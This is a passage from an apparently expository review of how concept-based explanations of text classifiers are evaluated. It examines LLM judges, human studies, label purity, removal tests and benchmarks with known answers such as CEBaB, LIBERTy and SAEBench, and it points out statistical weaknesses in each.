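No method reached an average of 2, the score for a concept with some connection to the label. If the reported standard deviation of 0.877 describes single ratings, the judges rated about 45 percent of CLVQ-VAE's concepts poor and 34 percent good. The paper's abstract reports that judges ranked CLVQ-VAE first in 66.7 percent of comparisons, but each comparison was between only two methods. Among all four methods, CLVQ-VAE came first in a third of the settings, as often as the cross-layer SAE, and its advantage is that it never came last.

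Garg and colleagues measured agreement among the judges with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges rank the methods identically. W was 0.900 on Jigsaw, 0.475 on the movie reviews and 0.225 on AG News. Random rankings by n judges have an average W of 1/n, or 0.25 for four judges, so the judges agreed no better than chance on AG News.

### Guessing the prediction from a word cloud

Garg and colleagues also ran a study with 14 people. For each of 19 movie reviews, participants saw a word cloud of the concept assigned to the most influential word, but not the review or any label. They guessed whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative" and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They guessed correctly 78.2 percent of the time with word clouds from CLVQ-VAE and 54.1 percent with those from clustering. Their average confidence was 8.4 with CLVQ-VAE and 6.0 with clustering. Agreement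 between participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.864 with CLVQ-VAE and 0.59 with clustering.

That makes 266 guesses per method, but people agreed so closely about CLVQ-VAE's clouds that its 266 guesses provide little more information than 19 would. The result amounts to about 15 clouds out of 19, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 94 percent. With clustering, people agreed fairly often but still did little better than a coin toss, so some of those clouds must have pointed clearly to the wrong label.

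A cloud of praise words can pass this test without showing what the model used. Suppose a method has only two concepts, one with "outstanding, fantastic, superb" and one with "awful, dull, waste", and assigns them according to the model's prediction. People would guess the prediction right every time, because the clouds only have to separate positive from negative, but they would not learn whether the model had reacted to the acting, the plot or a stray phrase like "Sold as".

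Garg and colleagues reply that the model had misclassified roughly half of the 19 reviews, so someone who could recover only the true sentiment would guess the model's prediction correctly about half the time. They conclude that the clouds reflect the model's own logic, including its mistakes. But the overall figure of 78 percent doesn't establish this, because people would also reach it if they were right about all ten correct predictions and 54 percent of the nine errors. The method also uses the predicted class to pick the influential word, so the choice of cloud can reveal the prediction.

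In one of their examples, the model classified as negative a favourable review that praised actors for their impressions of Marlon Brando's godfather and Sharon Stone. The word cloud contained "fake", "ripped", "parody" and "imitation", which suggests that the model treats imitation as a fault even when the reviewer admires it. This example is more informative than the score, because a cloud of general insults would have received the same credit.

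### Asking whether a concept helps

For LACOAT, Yu and colleagues asked four annotators directly whether the concepts were useful. The annotators knew the prediction and answered five questions about each of 50 samples. Two questions were about the concept, and three were about ChatGPT's short summary of how the concept related to the text. The table shows the number of favourable answers after combining the annotators' votes.

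| Question | Correct predictions (28) | Wrong predictions (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept related to the text? | 28 | 20 |
| Does the concept help explain the prediction? | 27 | 17 |
| Does the summary help explain the prediction? | 16 | 1 |
| Does the summary describe the concept accurately? | 17 | 5 |
| Is the summary relevant to the task? | 17 | 6 |

The annotators found the concept helpful for 44 of the 50 predictions, including 17 of the 22 wrong ones. The concepts may have revealed what went wrong, but people are also good at finding a reason for an answer they have already seen, and the study did not control for that. Yu and colleagues could have shown some annotators a concept from a different review with the same predicted label. If those concepts had seemed nearly as helpful, the annotators' judgments would mostly reflect the label.

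Yu and colleagues withheld the predicted label from ChatGPT to avoid biasing the summaries. When the prediction was wrong, ChatGPT mostly reported no relationship between the text and the concept, which annotators found unhelpful. When they did supply the label, ChatGPT explained how the text, the concept and the label fitted together, whether or not the label was correct. The judges in the CLVQ-VAE study may have done the same, since they were also language models and always knew the predicted label.

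In a further comparison, four annotators rated the explanations that LACOAT, integrated gradients and Cockatiel, another concept method, gave for 100 predictions. Yu and colleagues report that LACOAT's average rating was as good as or better than those of both other methods on 89 percent of the samples, a figure that includes ties. The annotators saw concepts from three layers for LACOAT but only one layer for each of the other methods, so they may have preferred LACOAT partly because it showed them more.

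People can be more critical when they can test a concept. Kerrigan and colleagues gave five PhD students who study interpretability 30 minutes to explore SAE features from an AG News classifier. The students could see the topic labels and rank features by the share of activating articles with a given true or predicted topic, a measure similar to label purity. They could also type in their own text and see whether it activated a feature. Some doubted the quality of the SAE, partly because they could not reproduce a feature's behaviour on their own examples, a problem that a word cloud would not have revealed.

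### Judges' favourites and removal effects

Yu and colleagues gave the judges for VQLC a harder task. Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek ranked the concepts from VQLC, K-Means and LACOAT for 50 texts in each of 12 settings. The judges received the prediction, but were instructed to prefer concepts that matched the specific topic or event in the text and not to reward general overlap. For an article about oil prices and a slowing economy, VQLC's concept was about oil and economic growth, while LACOAT's was about jobless claims and factory orders. Both fit the label Business, so the judges could not rank them by the label alone.

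This ranking comes closer to measuring something beyond the label, but it measures how well a concept fits the text, which may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. A search engine that returned the five most similar training articles would satisfy these instructions very well without using the classifier.

The table compares the method the judges preferred with the method whose concepts, when removed, changed the model's confidence most. An average rank of 1 is best. The table leaves out BERT, for which the judges preferred VQLC on every dataset.

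| Model and dataset | Judges' favourite (average rank) | Its removal effect | Largest removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, AG News | LACOAT (1.77) | 0.722 | VQLC, 0.726 |
| RoBERTa, movies | VQLC (1.82) | 0.493 | K-Means, 0.499 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | VQLC (1.84) | 0.466 | K-Means, 0.483 |
| Llama-2, AG News | K-Means (1.19) | 0.010 | VQLC, 0.028 |
| Llama-2, movies | LACOAT (1.66) | 0.041 | VQLC, 0.060 |
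| Llama-2, Jigsaw | LACOAT (1.58) | 0.080 | VQLC, 0.123 |
| Qwen2.5, AG News | VQLC (2.00) | 0.195 | K-Means, 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5, movies | VQLC (1.92) | 0.090 | VQLC, 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5, Jigsaw | VQLC (1.88) | 0.168 | VQLC, 0.168 |

The same method does best on both tests in two of the nine settings, compared with an average of three if the choices were random. Several of the mismatches mean little, because the removal effects on RoBERTa are nearly identical for all three methods. The most striking mismatch is for Llama-2 on AG News, where K-Means has by far the best rank but the smallest removal effect, though removal changed about 35 percent of predictions for all three methods. The judges' low agreement in that setting (a W of 0.300, against about 0.33 for three judges ranking at random) is also hard to interpret, because the average ranks show that they gave many ties, which can lower W.

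Llama-2 on the movie reviews is a less ambiguous case. The judges clearly preferred LACOAT to VQLC (1.66 against 2.03), but removing VQLC's concepts changed more predictions (37 percent, against 32 percent for LACOAT).

Garg and colleagues report a similar split between ways of choosing a codebook's starting vectors. Starting from ordinary K-means centres gave the lowest accuracy after removal in 7 of 12 settings. The judges slightly preferred spherical K-means, which groups hidden states by direction and ignores their length. Garg and colleagues suggest a trade-off between concepts that matter to the model and concepts that people find coherent. The evidence is thin, because the judges' win rates of 62.5 and 58.3 percent are 15 and 14 wins out of 24.

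When Garg and colleagues compared CLVQ-VAE with other methods, they chose its starting vectors with ordinary K-means for the removal tests and with spherical K-means for the tests with judges. The 93 percent fall in accuracy and the 66.7 percent win rate therefore come from different codebooks, and the results don't show that one codebook does well on both tests.

### What label purity rewards

Label purity is the share of a concept's members that come from texts with the concept's most common label, and computing it requires no judge. Garg and colleagues average it over all codebook vectors with at least five words. They report 0.691 for RoBERTa on the movie reviews, compared with 0.50 for random assignment.

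The chance level of 0.50 is correct only for vectors with many words. If a vector receives five words at random from two equally common labels, the more common label will cover 69 percent of them on average. With 16 words, the average is 60 percent. The fewer words each vector has, the more of the 0.691 could be due to chance.

Even with the right baseline, purity measures only how well a codebook sorts words by label. Two vectors that copied RoBERTa's prediction would have a purity of about 0.96. Garg and colleagues also show that texts with the same label share more vectors than equally similar texts with different labels, but this also measures how closely the codebook follows the label.

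Purity is also a poor guide to removal effects. The table shows both for CLVQ-VAE, with the relative fall in probe accuracy after removal.

| Model | Movies: purity | Movies: fall | Jigsaw: purity | Jigsaw: fall | AG News: purity | AG News: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.691 | 93% | 0.646 | 33% | 0.353 | 86% |
| BERT | 0.667 | 36% | 0.601 | 18% | 0.357 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.694 | 30% | 0.621 | 30% | 0.389 | 15% |
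| Llama-2 | 0.761 | 13% | 0.659 | 6% | 0.465 | 2% |

Llama-2 has the highest purity and the smallest fall on all three datasets. The models differ in their layers and in how Garg and colleagues built the sentence vectors, so this doesn't prove that purity makes removal less effective. But it does mean that high purity is not a substitute for a removal test.

### Testing the measures themselves

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, borrowed methods from psychology to check whether such measures can be trusted. They tested the measures on neurons and SAE features from small language models, mainly Pythia-70M. A reliable measure should give similar results when researchers run it twice on the same concepts and on different samples of text. They required a score of at least 0.9 on both checks.

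Four measures failed. The automated interpretability score, a kind of measure that Heap and colleagues also tried on randomised models, varied too much between runs, probably because the model's answers involve random sampling. Two measures based on how often words occur together and one based on the gradient of the training loss failed on different samples of text.

Li and colleagues also asked three people to rate the concepts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. The average similarity between the embeddings of a concept's most typical words had a rank correlation of 0.56 with these ratings. The language model's score had a correlation of 0.54 and cost about a dollar per concept. The embedding measure can therefore replace the language model to estimate human ratings, though it gives a high score to any group of similar words, such as "awful, dreadful, terrible".

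Correlations between measures of readability and faithfulness were weak, ranging from 0.0 to 0.3, which Li and colleagues welcomed as a sign that the measures capture different properties. The exact figures may not carry over to sentiment classifiers, but they suggest that the mismatch between VQLC's judges and its removal tests is normal. They are also a good reason not to treat a high rating as indirect evidence that a model uses a concept.

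The faithfulness measures didn't always agree with each other either. Their correlations averaged about 0.5, but the effect of removal on the training loss correlated at only 0.13 with a gradient measure for the predicted word.

### Predicting outputs from concepts

Simulation tests rely on checkable predictions instead of opinions. The most common version, the automated interpretability score, measures how well a language model can predict a concept's activity from a description. Feldhus and Kopf note that when researchers first applied this test to GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of its 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more out of 1. They also warn that a high score may reflect the model's skill at spotting patterns instead of a good description.

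In ConSim, a 2025 framework by Antonin Poché and colleagues, a language model receives a concept-based explanation of a classifier and tries to predict the classifier's output. This tests the concepts together with their presentation, so a good concept with a confusing description can fail.

On an easy dataset, the simulator's own skill is a serious problem. RoBERTa labels 95.98 percent of the 856 movie-review development items correctly. A simulator that ignored the concepts and gave the correct label every time would therefore match RoBERTa on about 822 items, leaving only 34 where an explanation could help. The useful quantity is the improvement over the same simulator without concepts:

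gain = (agreement with the model, given the concepts) − (agreement with the model, without them)

Including more of the model's errors, as Garg and colleagues did in their human study, leaves more room for a gain. But the gain can still come from a leak if the simulator receives the concept assigned to the text it has to judge. When nearly all of that concept's members are negative, the simulator can infer the answer from the concept. A stricter test would provide concepts and predictions for one set of texts, then ask about new texts without giving their concepts.

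### What a fair test would hide

Withholding the predicted label from the judge only partly helps, because the judge can usually infer it from the review. The judge needs a question that can't be answered from the label alone. A researcher could show the judge the invented review with five word clouds, all from concepts found mostly in negative reviews, and ask which one the method had assigned to it. The clouds might be about slow plots, dialogue, special effects, casting and music. A judge who knew only that the prediction was "negative" would be right 20 percent of the time, and so would any judge if the method's negative concepts were interchangeable.

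The researcher would also have to delete words that the cloud shares with the review. Otherwise the judge could match "drags" with "drags" and ignore the rest. The clouds should not carry method names. The prompts for both the CLVQ-VAE and VQLC judges have a slot for the name of the method or configuration, and a familiar name could affect the judge's answer. As in a removal test, the researcher should choose the influential word without using the predicted class.

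A good result would show that the concepts carry meaning beyond the label, but the model might still not use that meaning. People could test whether it does by using a concept to predict the model's mistakes. Someone who had seen the cloud about imitation might expect the model to classify favourable reviews as negative when they praise an actor's impression of a celebrity. Researchers could write twenty such reviews, along with twenty that praise the same actor's singing, and count how many of each the model classifies as negative.

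## Tests in which the right concept is known

Rewriting reviews to test the imitation concept would check one concept in one classifier. Larger benchmarks run similar checks on concepts that researchers choose in advance. The researchers change one aspect of a text, or plant a pattern in the training data, and check whether an explanation method finds it.

### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

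*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. Crowd workers rewrote each review as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. They could make that aspect positive, negative or unmentioned, but had to leave everything else alone. This expanded the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects in each text, and five rated its overall sentiment from one to five stars.

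Their toy example is a four-star review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." If the review calls the lobster terrible instead, the rating falls to two stars. If it doesn't mention the lobster, the rating falls to three.

To find a concept's real effect on a classifier f, a researcher runs f on the original review x and the edited review x′:

effect = f(x′) − f(x)

An explanation method has to estimate this effect without access to x′, and its error is the average distance between its estimates and the measured effects. If the edit lowers the probability of a favourable rating from 0.8 to 0.3, the effect is −0.5, and an estimate of −0.4 is off by 0.1.

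Abraham and colleagues compared six methods, including ConceptSHAP, with a simple baseline. The baseline looks for another real review with the same aspect labels as x′ and uses the classifier's output on that review instead. Most of the methods did not beat it.

The classifier's accuracy can't rank these methods, because they all explain the same classifier. Scoring concepts by how well they predict the classifier's output can even favour the wrong concept. Suppose a classifier's rating depends only on the food, with five stars when it is good and two when it is bad. Half the reviews praise the service, and 80 percent of those also praise the food, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The average rating is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 stars for reviews that praise the service and 2.6 for the others. Service appears to add 1.8 stars and predicts the classifier's output 80 percent of the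 time, but editing only what a review says about service doesn't change the output. A faithful explanation must therefore give service an effect of zero, even if diners care about it.

### Texts generated from a causal graph

A person who edits a review can only guess what the same diner would have written after a different meal. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this guess by generating the original texts too. They draw a graph of which concepts affect which others, and set each concept's value with equations that include random noise. A language model then writes a text from those values, a template and an author persona. To make the edited version, they change one concept, recompute every concept that depends on it using the same noise, and have the language model write a new text with the same template and persona.

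This answer key includes indirect effects. If education affects work experience in the graph, changing a candidate's education also changes the jobs on the CV. A CEBaB editor would have kept the jobs the same.

The three datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and workplace violence. Toker and colleagues add order-faithfulness, a measure of whether a method ranks the effects of different changes correctly. Suppose one change to a CV alters the probability of "qualified" by −0.30 and another by −0.05. Estimates of −3.0 and −0.5 are ten times too large, but they rank the changes correctly. Estimates of −0.05 and −0.10 are much closer to the true values but reverse the order, which would mislead someone who wanted to know which change mattered more.

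Across five models, the best methods used hidden states from a model fine-tuned on the dataset to match each text with a similar generated one. These methods closely resemble CEBaB's simple baseline and still left substantial room for improvement.

The benchmark also measures how strongly the models react to each concept. Fine-tuned models could track the effects built into the data, while some general-purpose models, such as the older GPT-4o, hardly reacted to demographic concepts. Accuracy could mislead an auditor here, because if the equations let race influence the "qualified" label, a classifier that uses race can be more accurate than one that ignores it.

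*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the same idea to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. On one medical exam question, the patient's living conditions and medical history had the largest effects on a Claude model's answers (at least 0.38 each). The model's explanations often left both out but always mentioned the physical examination, which had an effect of 0.05. Marking the answers right or wrong would not have revealed this mismatch.

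### Professors, nurses and a planted shortcut

Researchers can also know the right concept in advance by planting a shortcut in the training data. Suppose they take short biographies of professors and nurses and keep only the male professors and the female nurses. One classifier might learn to recognise profession and another to recognise gender. Both would score 100 percent on new biographies selected in the same way. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of all four combinations of profession and gender, the profession classifier would still score 100 percent, but the gender classifier would score 50. This difference in accuracy exposes the shortcut, but someone has to suspect gender before building the balanced set.

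Karvonen and colleagues use this design in SAEBench to test whether an SAE has separate features for the two concepts. Their spurious-correlation removal test has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on hidden states from the biased set.
2. Train a second probe to predict gender, and use it to find the SAE features that contribute most to gender (20 in the main results).
3. Set those features to zero, adding back the part of the hidden state that the SAE failed to rebuild.
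4. Measure how accurately the first classifier now predicts profession on the balanced set.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (ideal accuracy − accuracy before)

The ideal is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If deletion raises accuracy from 62 to 83 percent and the ideal is 97 percent, the score is 21/35 = 0.6. The test uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories. In the Amazon reviews, the planted shortcut is sentiment, so a good SAE lets the researcher delete sentiment and keep the product category.

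An edit scores well in this test only if it raises accuracy, and general damage to the hidden state would push accuracy toward 50 percent. In the removal tests on movie reviews and news, such damage alone could earn a good score.

The test also showed differences between SAE designs that scored almost the same on sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues report that designs with several levels of features, such as the Matryoshka SAE, beat the others by 30 to 40 percent on some measures, including this one. The advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, which may represent professions and demographics less robustly. Most designs also did worse as the dictionary grew. Feature splitting would have this effect, because if the SAE spreads a concept over 60 features, deleting 20 of them removes only part of it.

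### Deleting one class and checking the others

Few datasets have a convenient shortcut like gender, so Karvonen and colleagues also developed targeted probe perturbation, which needs only several classes. They train a yes-or-no probe for each of five professions, find the features that matter most to each probe, and delete one profession's features at a time:

score = (average fall for the matching probe) − (average fall for the other probes)

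If deleting the accountant features lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 30 points and the other probes' accuracy by 2, accountants contribute 0.28 to the score. A dictionary that used the same features for accountants and attorneys could still predict both professions well, but it would score badly on this test because each deletion would lower both probes' accuracy.

Even when the classes are known, the score needs a random-model baseline. SAEs trained on a Pythia-1B model with random weights scored higher on this test than SAEs trained on the normal model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly, because probes on the random model are less accurate to begin with. SAEs trained on the normal model did much better on sparse probing and spurious-correlation removal.

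Both of these tests measure the effect of a deletion on probes. RAVEL, another test in SAEBench, measures how changing feature values affects the language model's own output. For example, the researcher copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". The model should then complete a sentence about Paris's country with "Japan", but still give French as the language of Paris. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute with success at preserving the others.

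### Accurate features that mix two factors

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, used biographies to measure directly whether features separate known factors. They imagined a language model that judges whether a person earns a six-figure salary, and set its answers by a rule. The model usually answers "yes" for high-income occupations and "no" for low-income ones, and its answer depends on gender for medium-income occupations. The factors to recover are therefore gender and occupation level.

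They scored the learned features in two main ways. Informativeness measures how much the features together reveal about the factors, and is close to a prediction score. Disentanglement measures how far each feature captures only one factor. The table compares their method with two simpler ones. The first comparison uses artificial data that mixes two factors linearly, and the second uses Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for the biographies.

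| Method | Artificial data: informativeness | Artificial data: disentanglement | Biographies: informativeness | Biographies: disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the input | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Rebuild the input and predict the answer | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Goyal and colleagues' method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

On the artificial data, all three methods get a perfect informativeness score, although two of them mix the factors together. On the biographies, adding the prediction goal raises informativeness from 0.49 to 0.84, while disentanglement stays close to zero.

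Existing SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B showed the same gap between informativeness and disentanglement. With all 32,000 features, informativeness averaged 0.95 across layers, but disentanglement averaged only 0.58. Even when Goyal and colleagues picked the most predictive feature for each factor, disentanglement reached at most 0.76, in a layer where informativeness was 0.62.

The comparison favours the paper's own method, which trains on the answer groups, while the SAEs were general-purpose. The data were also built to satisfy the method's main assumption, that changing a single factor can be enough to change the answer. Because a rule supplied the answers, the experiment doesn't show how Llama would judge anyone's salary.

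### Swapping identity words in comments

For toxicity, a useful answer key is that replacing one group's name with another should usually leave the toxicity score unchanged. Ranjbar and colleagues used this to adjust their concept bottleneck for Civil Comments after training. They froze the whole model and learned only a multiplier, or gate, for each concept value, plus a small offset:

score = Σ (concept value × weight × gate) + constant

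The gates start near 1, and a penalty keeps them there. Training rewards gates that preserve the original predictions, reduce false alarms on comments that mention groups, and make the score change less when identity words are swapped. Nobody has to pick out the identity concepts by hand.

| Measure | Before | After | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in score after a swap | 0.448 | 0.236 | Lower |
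| 90th percentile of that change | 1.096 | 0.587 | Lower |
| F1 for toxicity | 0.708 | 0.698 | Higher |
| BPSN AUC | 0.905 | 0.934 | Higher |
| BNSP AUC | 0.970 | 0.951 | Higher |
| Calibration error | 0.279 | 0.315 | Lower |

BPSN AUC is the probability that a toxic comment mentioning no group scores higher than a harmless comment that mentions one. It is low when the model wrongly flags harmless comments that mention a group. BNSP AUC compares toxic comments that mention a group with harmless ones that don't, and it is low when the model misses toxic comments that mention a group. Lowering the score of every comment that mentions a group would raise BPSN AUC and lower BNSP AUC, which is the pattern in the table. Ranjbar and colleagues present the result as a trade-off and say that it doesn't eliminate bias.

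F1 fell slightly, but the effect of swapping identity words, which F1 doesn't measure, nearly halved. The smaller effect doesn't prove that the concepts isolate identity, because setting every gate to 0.53 would also cut the effect by 47 percent without changing how the model ranks any two comments. The AUCs changed, so the learned gates did more than shrink everything uniformly, but uniform shrinking could still account for part of the reduction in the effect.

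Training also directly rewarded the gates for smaller swap effects, and the only published comparison is between the model with gates and the model without them. A good control would scramble the concept values with a random rotation and train the same number of gates on the result. If those gates worked just as well, the improvement would not depend on having found good concepts.

### Erasing a concept but not its correlates

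When the right concept is known, researchers can also check whether a removal took out too much or too little. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, describe a toy language in which 70 percent of the verbs are "goes" and 30 percent are "walk". One number in the hidden state represents the verb and another represents singular or plural. If a researcher deletes the second number, the first still reveals whether the verb is singular, because "goes" is always singular and "walk" is always plural. All 0.88 bits of the original information about singular or plural remain. A probe's accuracy would suggest that the erasure had failed, and the only way to reduce that accuracy to chance would be to delete the verb as well.

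Biographies have the same problem. If most nurses in the data are women, erasing everything that predicts gender also erases much of what identifies nurses.

Guerner and colleagues break the correlation by combining the concept part of one hidden state with the remaining part of another, chosen independently. In a good split, as measured on these combinations, the concept part contains all the information about the concept and nothing else, and the remaining part contains all the other information and none about the concept.

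CEBaB shows a second weakness of deletion. Deleting the food concept is like removing any mention of food from a review. That edit lowers the lobster review's rating by one star, while making the food terrible lowers it by two. INLP, an erasure method in Abraham and colleagues' comparison, doesn't use the aspect's new value, so it can't give different estimates for the two edits. Guerner and colleagues found that an intervention that changes the concept part improved the estimates from both INLP and LEACE, a newer erasure method.

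*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) derives erasure and replacement from the same calculation. Suppose one number in the hidden state averages 2 for women's biographies, with a standard deviation of 1, and −2 for men's, with a standard deviation of 2. A woman's biography with the value 3 is one standard deviation above the women's average. Erasure replaces the 3 with 1, the number of standard deviations, which doesn't depend on gender. Replacement changes the 3 to the value one standard deviation above the men's average, which is −2 + 2 = 0. The full method repeats a more flexible version of this step on hundreds of rotated dimensions.

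After this erasure, probes on BERT's hidden states for biographies predicted gender at about chance. Saillenfest then trained new classifiers to predict profession, which reached 70.2 percent accuracy, compared with 80.0 percent without erasure. The gender gap, which summarises how differently the classifiers recognise men and women in the same profession, fell from 0.164 to 0.091. Because these classifiers were new, the fall in accuracy measures lost information about professions, not how much the original classifier used gender.

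A small gap is not enough either, because a classifier that ignored the biography would have no gap. KRaM, an earlier method, had a gap of only 0.056 but an accuracy of 51.2 percent.

The replacement vectors can also serve as extra training data. Saillenfest paired 50,000 original tweets with versions in which the method had changed the author's race in the hidden state. Classifiers trained on both were 75.6 percent accurate, compared with 75.8 percent for the original classifiers, but the gap between racial groups fell from 0.155 to 0.109. Moving each hidden state by the difference between the groups' averages left the gap at 0.154. Accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences in the gap, because it was nearly the same for all of the classifiers.

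### Edits that change too much

Rewritten texts are useful for checking a discovered concept only if the rewriting changes just the intended concept. Saillenfest converted the replacement vectors for 628 short biographies back into text. About 85 percent of the gendered words matched the new gender, compared with 65 percent for the better of two simpler methods, but much more of the other wording changed too. One original biography described a man who studied at Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and earned a doctorate at the University of South Carolina. The rewritten version describes a woman, but it also moves the college to South Carolina and gives her a doctorate from a nonexistent "Eric University". If a classifier's output differed between the two biographies, it would be unclear whether gender or education was the reason.

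Human editors cause smaller versions of this problem. In CEBaB's toy example, the edit that makes noise positive adds praise for the music, which a classifier could treat as praise for the ambiance. Edits that remove an aspect also shorten the review. The texts in LIBERTy follow their graph exactly, but Toker and colleagues call them "silver" rather than gold because both the graph and the texts are artificial. *Walk the Talk?* uses edits by a language model and lists better edits as future work.

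### Concepts that nobody named in advance

All of these benchmarks give credit only for the concepts they list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests examine only a fraction of an SAE's features, because reliable labels exist for few of the concepts in a language model. Suppose a method discovers that a restaurant classifier reacts strongly to complaints about waiting times. On CEBaB, this finding would either count as service or earn no credit, while a method that found only food, service, ambiance and noise could get a perfect score. If Peng and colleagues are right that SAEs are most useful for finding unknown concepts, these benchmarks do not measure the main advantage of SAEs.

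Researchers could still test the discovered concept afterwards by having people rewrite reviews that mention long waits so that the food arrives promptly. But every new concept would need its own edits, so the method would lose the convenience that made sentiment, toxicity and topic labels attractive. A language model could write the edits more cheaply, as in LIBERTy, but someone would still have to check that changing the wait had not also changed other details, such as how friendly the waiter seems.
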